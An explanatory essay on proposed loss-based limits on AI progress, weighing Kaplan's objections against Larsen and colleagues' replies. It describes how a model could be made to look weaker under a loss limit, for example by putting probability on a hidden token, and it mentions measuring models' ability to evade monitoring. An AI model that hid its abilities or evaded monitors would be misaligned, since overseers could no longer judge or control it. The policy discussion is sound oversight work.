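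Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. The choice of text used to measure perplexity, such as code or web pages, made little difference. If closed models follow the same pattern, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't confident that they do, especially since developers under such a limit would put far more effort into the later stages of training.

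Kaplan's second objection, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

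A developer could easily use a subtler trick, having its model always put 3% of the probability on a meaningless token that users never see. Every real token would then have 97% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, that is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and o3. Deleting the extra token would restore the original model.

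Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model further to elicit abilities that the developer had hidden. A loss limit, like a capability threshold, gives developers a motive to make a model look weaker than it is. The advantage of a loss limit is that auditors have fewer places to check.

The third objection is that developers would do more reinforcement learning if they limited only pretraining. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of giving models goals that people didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) mentions that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call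 the unused discoveries an overhang. Models could improve very quickly once somebody lifted or broke the limit.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These three cover most of what loss leaves out, but they bring back difficulties that loss avoids. Tests of overall capability and of evading monitoring both depend on prompts, scaffolds and budgets, and the evasion results also depend on how good the monitor is. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers, according to oaoage.

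Anthropic's capabilities index makes comparison easier because it places OpenAI's models and Anthropic's on a single scale, but Anthropic calculates it partly from internal results that a rival can't check. Measures of the speed of AI research are even harder to share, because Anthropic redacts many of its own. If the companies exchanged the settings behind these figures as well as the figures, they would remove much of the difficulty of comparing them without having to agree on a single test.

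Despite their criticisms, Larsen and colleagues support even the simple version of Pachocki's limit. They think companies could amend a common standard as its flaws became clear, and that egregious cheating would probably be noticed. Their support depends on a reasonable third party deciding whether a developer has kept to the limit, and Pachocki did not propose one.
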